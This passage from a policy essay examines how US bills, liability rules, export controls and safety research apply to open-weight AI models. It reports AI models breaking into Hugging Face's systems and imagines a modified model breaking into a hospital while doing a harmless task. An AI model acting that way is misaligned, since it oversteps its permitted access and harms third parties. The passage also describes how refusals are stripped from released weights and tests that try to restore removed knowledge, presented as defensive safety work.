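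The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would cover this one. If the company had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, it would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for an outside audit every year. Only a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an assessment by a government-licensed independent organisation.

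These duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. This protects universities and volunteer groups, but a well-funded start-up that gave its models away might earn too little to be covered, even if it had spent billions. Open-weight developers are more likely than others to be in that position.

Publishing the weights would count as deployment, because the July text defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". If the company sold access first and published the weights later, publishing them could count as a "substantial modification" that required a new look at the risks. That is sensible, since a model that is safe behind a company's filters may not be safe without them.

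The July text would allow a risk if the model's expected benefits outweighed it. SB 1047 had no such test, and neither does the six-step method for estimating marginal risk. An open-weight developer could therefore count its model's value to researchers and small businesses. But it might not be able to argue that a rival's open model already gave people the same dangerous information. The July text excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so information available only from another model still counts as a risk. This would stop developers from justifying each release by pointing to the last one. However, another clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a company could argue that anything a downloadable model provides is public and so falls outside the clause.

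Someone who removes the refusals from a company's open-weight model would probably have no significant duties. Trahan's office explains in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that the operations count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification. Read literally, that might make this person the developer of a frontier model after a weekend of inexpensive work, but the plan and audit requirements apply only to developers who have spent at least $1 billion. The company would have to consider such modifications in advance, because the July text defines catastrophic risk to include foreseeable harm to which the company's deployment of the model materially contributes, and anyone who publishes weights can foresee that someone will remove the refusals.

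Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing a model. Approval of an open model would be irreversible in practice, so a cautious regulator might approve a model as a paid service but refuse to let the company publish the weights. This could happen even if the bill's text treated both kinds of release the same.

The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would face the same choice. To learn what the stranger could do with the model, they would have to fine-tune it themselves and test a version without refusals. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would also come too late to stop the modified copy, although the secretary might be able to make the company stop distributing the original.

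### Would the SAFE AI Act end open releases?

Defenders of open weights have good reason to worry about the combination of approval and liability in the SAFE AI Act. The approval requirement alone would not end open releases. A model that could not do serious harm even with its refusals removed should pass the tests, and the sponsors describe the bill as covering only frontier models. But an evaluator who took the standards seriously would probably block a model like GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks and has safeguards that are easy to remove. Many safety researchers want such models blocked.

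Liability could discourage a much wider range of releases. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, OpenAI would presumably have had to pay for the damage when its models broke into Hugging Face in July, even though it did not want them to attack another company.

The rule is harder to apply to the stranger's copy. If the stranger tells the modified model to attack a hospital, the stranger intended the attack, so this kind of liability may not apply. If the stranger asks for help with a harmless task and the model breaks into a hospital's systems to complete it, nobody intended the break-in, and a court would have to decide whether the model still legally belonged to the company that trained it. SB 1047 faced a similar dispute over derivative models, but it held developers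 to a standard of reasonable care. A rule that made them pay however careful they had been would be stricter.

It would also be a worse bargain for open developers than for closed ones. A company that sells access earns money from each customer to offset the risk, while a company that gives away weights takes on more risk with every download and usually earns nothing from it. Even a small chance of a very large judgment might lead its lawyers to advise against releasing the weights.

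The sponsors did not answer this objection when they announced the outline. None of the three mentions open weights in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and the announcement promised due process. Those assurances help a developer who wants to challenge an order, but they don't settle who is liable for a modified copy. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice from experts and safety leaders, so they have time to address the problem. They could end the original developer's liability once someone else has substantially changed the model, though a careless developer would then benefit from how easily others can change it.

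Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If that gap held, developers could by then have published open models as capable at hacking as the best closed ones of early 2028. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but officials would have to recognise the danger before the weights were public.

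### Bans, export controls and safe harbours

All of this depends on American officials being able to reach the developer. The July FRONTIER text applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which might include a Chinese company that offers its model to Americans. But the Commerce Department can't put evaluators in Z.ai's offices without China's consent. The bills would therefore mostly affect American developers, although the strongest open models have recently come from China.

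Congress or the administration could instead ban Chinese models. A ban would affect American businesses, cloud companies and websites that host models, because they have offices, bank accounts and lawyers. It would make the models harder to find and stop most companies from building products on them. People who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them at home, legally or not, and a ban would have little effect on criminal gangs abroad. It would also take useful tools from defenders, such as the model Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in. Because a ban would do little to stop misuse, the main argument for it is that it would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers.

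**Export controls** can apply to weights or to the chips that train and run models. Controls on weights work on closed models, as in June, when a Commerce Department order took two of Anthropic's models offline, but they work badly on published ones. The Biden administration recognised this in January 2025, when it required licences to export the weights of the most heavily trained closed models but left out already published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule within months. A government could go further and treat posting weights online as an export, which would amount to requiring permission to publish. Such a rule would affect the next American release, but not existing copies of earlier ones.

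Chip controls, which Dario Amodei prefers, cannot delete a downloaded model, but they can make it harder to run. The largest open models need more hardware than most people own, so chip controls could limit how many copies a hostile group abroad could run at once, and might slow the training of the next model. They offer less protection against an attacker who needs only one copy for a short time, or who rents computers in a country without controls.

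A **safe harbour** for open releases would shield developers from some lawsuits if they completed agreed tests before publishing, including tests of a version fine-tuned to remove refusals. This would encourage testing without requiring it, and would reduce the uncertainty about what counts as reasonable care that troubled open developers in California. It would also reward companies for looking for dangers they might otherwise prefer not to know about.

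The weakness of a safe harbour is that its protection would last as long as the weights, but the tests would show only what the model could be made to do at the time. Someone might later find a better way to draw out its abilities. If the model then caused great harm, the victims might have nobody to sue except an untraceable stranger. Congress could limit the shield to harms that the tests were designed to detect, or deny it to a developer who hid bad results. People who downloaded the model could still ignore these conditions and the rest of the scheme.

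Governments have to reach that person in other ways. Police can investigate the crime, cloud companies can check who rents large numbers of processors, and laboratories can control dangerous materials. These measures work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook, but they depend on someone noticing in time.

### The coalitions of autumn 2026

In 2024, the two movements fought over a single California bill. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face demanded changes to it, while several safety groups sponsored or supported it. By late 2026, the movements were no longer so clearly divided.

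The open-source groups had changed their position least. Mozilla and EleutherAI signed the July letter against premature restrictions, much as they had warned about SB 1047, and they had never opposed every duty on developers. Nvidia, Microsoft and many cloud companies also signed, which gave the groups wealthier allies than before. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Not all advocates of open weights share Nvidia's interest in selling chips to China, but the company's troubles could still hurt their campaign, because Nvidia has been one of its most prominent voices.

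Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had made open source central to its case against SB 1047, had turned to election spending. The firm, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had together given more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that wanted to discourage AI regulation. In October the group reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while groups supporting AI safety had become a major source of money, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

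Some on the political right backed limited regulation. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the original FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far. He liked that it left technical standards to licensed organisations, which could update them, instead of fixing them in law. That flexibility might help open developers if the organisations learned to test open models properly, or hurt them if a cautious assessor refused to accept any irreversible release.

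Democrats have changed their position more than any other group. Eight of California's congressional Democrats opposed SB 1047, partly because they feared that liability would end open releases, but Democrats lead all three current bills.

Anthropic, a closed laboratory, had given SB 1047 hesitant support and endorsed its successor. But in October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. That would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in July for mandatory tests of both open and closed models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic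 had promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected. Anthropic and the safety community had often seemed to be on the same side against open weights, but here they disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop the company itself.

In November that anger led people with opposing views on AI development to sign the MisAnthropic Statement, which accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to gain power. They included Nate Soares, who leads MIRI and wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of a campaigner for building AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety has a sister organisation that sponsored SB 1047, also signed. He said that many safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or funding, a claim that outsiders cannot easily check.

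Those who want a halt have reason to treat open weights as a secondary problem, because they fear superintelligence above all and the most advanced models are inside closed laboratories. In remarks quoted by Hashim and colleagues, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks people will probably need to slow development in some way, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If it came that soon, an open model several months behind the frontier would matter less than the model a company is using to design its successor.

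But open weights would matter more if the campaign for a slowdown succeeded. If American laboratories paused and open developers elsewhere did not, the best open models might catch up within months. Anyone could then use those models to do the research the laboratories had agreed to stop, to the extent their computing power allowed. A lasting halt would therefore have to cover open developers, including Chinese ones. Safety groups can stay neutral about open weights while they campaign for a slowdown, but they probably could not stay neutral for long after getting one.

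None of the three bills had become law by 4 December, and this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce them again. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-six is four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and President Trump could veto a bill that passed.

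Republicans may vote for a federal bill only if it overrides state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have done so while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models. Open developers would gain a single set of rules, but states could no longer try stricter or looser ones.

California may act first. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom in November called for the state to have emergency shutdown powers, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on its recommendations in January. Legislators will have to decide again how a shutdown order would apply to a model people have already downloaded. In 2024 they settled this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

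## Technical work that both sides support

While legislators argued over who could publish a model, researchers and engineers from both movements looked for ways to make published models safer. They have made progress on training and testing, but they still disagree about what should happen to a model that no available method can make safe.

### The Columbia Convening

On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco to discuss how openness could help AI safety. They had coordinated the 2023 letter that called openness "an antidote, not a poison", and had already held a meeting on what openness means for AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), the proceedings of that earlier meeting, lists Yann LeCun and the Open Source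 Initiative's Stefano Maffulli among its authors.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the November meeting. Its authors came from Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Meta and Mistral, as well as Google DeepMind and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on responsible AI. None listed an affiliation with MIRI, Redwood Research or the Center for AI Safety, so the people most worried about catastrophe had little part in writing it.

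The participants agreed that safety depends on the whole system around a model at least as much as on the model. Paid access to a closed model usually includes filters for harmful content, but a company that downloads an open model has to assemble its own, often from tools that don't work together. The group therefore mapped the existing tools and the gaps between them. It found too few safety tests for images, audio and languages other than English, and weak defences for AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Its recommendations informed parts of the French government's AI summit in February 2025.

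François and colleagues focused on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill. They left out attacks by skilled adversaries. They also left out anything a developer does before or during a model's main training, except removing child abuse images from datasets. Their five areas of risk did not include loss of control. These limits suited the developers they wanted to help, who build products on other people's models. The limits also made agreement easier, because the dispute over open weights is largely about skilled people with their own copy of a model, and filters around a model don't stop someone who can switch them off.

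### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

EleutherAI studied one of the omitted subjects with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned something dangerous, and further training can quickly undo them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it was better to keep the dangerous material out of the training data.

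The researchers filtered a large public collection of web text in two stages. A simple program searched every document for terms common in papers on risky biology and kept the roughly 92% that contained few of them. A small language model then classified each remaining document as one to keep or remove. The second stage used less than 1% as much computing as training the main model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the program had flagged.

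They then trained several models of the same design as EleutherAI's Pythia, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and compared them using multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the standard set of questions by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, and no better than chance on a harder version that did not show the options together. The researchers saw no loss of ability in subjects other than biology.

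The filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text it had removed, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Özcan and colleagues warn that well-meaning users can accidentally damage a model's safeguards when they adapt it. But when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on harmless encyclopedia articles, the filtered models still lacked the dangerous biology knowledge, while a leading safeguard of the usual kind soon stopped working.

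The main weakness of a filtered model is that it can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Adding other safeguards helped, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried. They point out that a person who can search for a document doesn't need a model to find it. This point is less reassuring if the model can piece together a method from many specialist papers, which is what the sponsors of California's SB 1047 worried about.

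Both camps have reason to support this work. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post presents it as an attempt to start from the values and needs of the open AI community, instead of borrowing safeguards designed for closed models. Stephen Casper of AISI told the University of Oxford that filtering could help developers "balance safety and innovation in open-source AI". Filtering also avoids the old dispute over licences, because a developer who has removed the knowledge from a model does not need a licence that forbids people to use it, and can release the model under an ordinary open-source one.

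But a developer who filters training data still decides what information to leave out of everyone else's copy of the model, and a vaccine researcher loses the same information as a terrorist. It is also uncertain how well filtering works in much larger models, or how well a test of factual knowledge measures the practical help a model could give. O'Brien and colleagues complained that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data without saying precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

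### Knowledge that a developer can remove

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps in its knowledge. A company that wanted a second version for trusted virologists would have to train it separately, which is very expensive for a leading model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to get several versions. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, a technology company, and two are at Anthropic.

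Their method, called GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. When the model trains on ordinary text, its general weights learn as usual. When it trains on virology, the virology module always learns, but the general weights are often frozen so that less of the knowledge ends up there. The output of each layer is a simple sum:

output = general part + *m*₁ × module 1 + *m*₂ × module 2 + …

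Each *m* is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if they delete it. Four modules give 2⁴, or 16, possible versions from a single training run.

The researchers scored each version by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 1 means the version predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. They first tried this on children's stories sorted by topic. The model scored 0.99 on stories about aliens with the module for that topic in place. On stories about deadlines, it scored 0.61 with that topic's module removed, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on them. Neither of the last two scores is near zero because predicting a story depends largely on knowing ordinary English.

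They then got similar results with real scientific papers and code. GRAM did better than filtering when half the data had no subject labels. This is useful because nobody can perfectly label all the text on the internet, and an unlabelled virology paper passes through a filter that relies on labels.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion weights | 5 billion weights |
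| Subjects removed | Biology related to weapons | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language |
| Cost to general ability | None observed outside biology | Small |
| Text used in trying to restore the knowledge | 305 million tokens | About 0.5 million tokens |
| Versions from one training run | 1 | Up to 16 |

The fourth row is a reason for caution, because GRAM has only been tested against a much weaker attempt to restore what it removed. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, which is only indirect evidence of how much the models would help with a task. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest model they tried. Removal worked better in larger models when compared with an ordinary model of the same size, but Roland and colleagues note that the larger models still had more knowledge of the removed subjects in absolute terms.

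Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that a dangerous ability might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two cleanly. Hacking is a likely example, since it draws on the same understanding of code as ordinary programming. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules and then publish the rest of the model. Dario Amodei had this research in mind when he wrote on Anthropic's website in July that there might be "promising methods" for making open-weight models safer. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, commented on a draft, which shows interest from the open side but is not an endorsement. People who fear concentrated power have a reason to be wary of GRAM, because the public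 would get the reduced model while the company kept the complete one and chose who else could use it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer also needs to know how dangerous a model could become after release. Most developers of open models had tested only whether the version they were about to publish refused harmful requests. Such tests are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the weights. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to find out by making the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained private copies to stop refusing and to become better at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

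OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for these tests. The first was whether an attacker could bring the larger model up to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI's safety advisory group answered no to the first question. The altered model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model already judged to be below the High level, on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it scored a point higher. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3.

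On the second question, Wallace and colleagues found that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best open model they tested, and in the SecureBio tests it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. But they had not given the other models the same harmful training, so the real difference was probably smaller.

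Filtering also produced a disappointing result. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. This suggests that a model can learn biology from half the usual amount of data. It does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which removed nearly everything it could find on its subject.

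OpenAI later explained that it had asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the tests because the training was so expensive. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited these to improvements that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that its staff could make within 14 working days. The review was therefore useful but not an independent verdict on whether to release the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who had worried that SB 1047 was too easy on open models, called the model card unique and wrote that developers had historically ignored the challenges of open models.

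Open-source advocates also had reasons to approve. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache licence, and its second question, about marginal risk, was one that researchers at EleutherAI, at Hugging Face and associated with Mozilla had wanted developers to answer. But few start-ups and no volunteer groups could afford such tests, and the tests could not rule out that someone would later find better methods of attack.

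### Letting tests decide how open a model is

Worst-case tests let developers choose how openly to release each model. Under tiered release, a developer might publish the weights of a model that stayed harmless even after testers tried to train it to do harm. It might share a riskier model only with vetted researchers, and offer the most dangerous only through a monitored service, or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, moving to the next as time passed without serious misuse, whereas under tiered release the test results would determine the level of access.

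Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would divide the decision among three groups. Developers and their funders would build in safeguards. Government AI safety institutes, independent specialists and international bodies would test the models and set standards for how much risk is acceptable. Governments would turn those standards into rules and enforce them. The think tank wants common standards because a model that one company considers too dangerous to publish may closely resemble one that another publishes after little testing. It noted that Meta had released the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment under its own safety framework.

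Both movements accept part of this idea. Amodei wrote in July that the risk of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". In their earlier lobbying of the EU, EleutherAI and its partners accepted the principle of heavier duties above a threshold.

They disagree about who bears the burden of proof. When the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new model, Özcan and colleagues would keep the weights private, while many defenders of openness would let the developer publish them.

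Open-source advocates have particular reason to dislike the middle tier. A model reserved for approved researchers is not open source, and vetting could shut out volunteers like those who started EleutherAI. Whoever chooses the tests also has power. François and colleagues warn that existing lists of AI harms probably give too much weight to the views of developers, and want the communities that AI affects to help decide what counts as safe. A safety institute could consult these communities, but that would be hard to do in the few weeks before a company's planned release.

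### Fully open models and shared tools

Some developers publish more than a model's weights. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with the training data, the code and copies of each model saved during training. It also offers a tool that searches the training data for passages matching a model's answer, so researchers can check whether the model may have copied a false or dangerous statement. The Open Source Initiative named OLMo and Pythia among the models that met its definition of open-source AI.

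*Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence that safety researchers need this kind of openness. The experiment depended on training otherwise similar models on different data, so nobody could have run it on a finished model like Llama. AISI, a government body, then helped to publish the models, the data and the filtering code, but researchers have to apply for access to the collection of biology papers used to build the filter.

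OLMo has always been well behind the most capable models, so releasing it has not required anyone to decide whether to be this open about a frontier model.

Tools for testing models are less divisive. AISI gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, and *Deep Ignorance* measured models' general ability with a free program maintained by EleutherAI. Google DeepMind has published Gemma Scope, which helps researchers study the inner workings of Google's open-weight Gemma models. François and colleagues quote two officials at the US cybersecurity agency, who wrote that most security experts think open security tools help defenders more than attackers. This is less certain for a tool that finds ways around an open-weight model's safeguards, because the model's developer can fix only the next release.

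### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The largest effort to share safety tools is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and roughly two dozen other organisations founded on 27 July 2026, three days after the technology companies' letter defending open weights. It aims to build free tools for protecting software and AI agents. w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation among the founders. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

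It has delivered some code. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia contributed NOOA, a framework that makes agents easier to test and audit. Within about a week, Microsoft had added PyRIT, which searches AI systems for weaknesses, and Amazon had added Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a program. These tools are useful, but PyRIT had been publicly available since 2024 and Cedar since 2023.

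The alliance's most original idea is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Organisations would report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses in confidence. The alliance would warn anyone affected, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. This resembles coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Hugging Face helped draft the proposal, and had a strong reason to want such a system after its own break-in in July.

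SAFE was still a proposal in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined by early August, although the break-ins caused by OpenAI and Anthropic models had made the need for such reports obvious. An exchange without these companies would miss many of the incidents it most needs to cover.

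Support from the safety community is also hard to find. Safety campaigners have long wanted companies to report incidents, but the founders named in the launch coverage are mostly technology and security companies. The alliance complains on its website that much of the discussion of AI safety "has focused on the model alone", and treats open weights as a foundation of security. Someone who thinks certain weights should stay private could use its tools without agreeing with this view.

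The alliance also has a critic on the open-source side in Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology. She said that "a more global and geographically-inclusive approach is needed" (Lwin, 2026). The strongest open-weight models come from China, so a mostly American alliance can offer their developers tools and advice but has little influence over what they publish.
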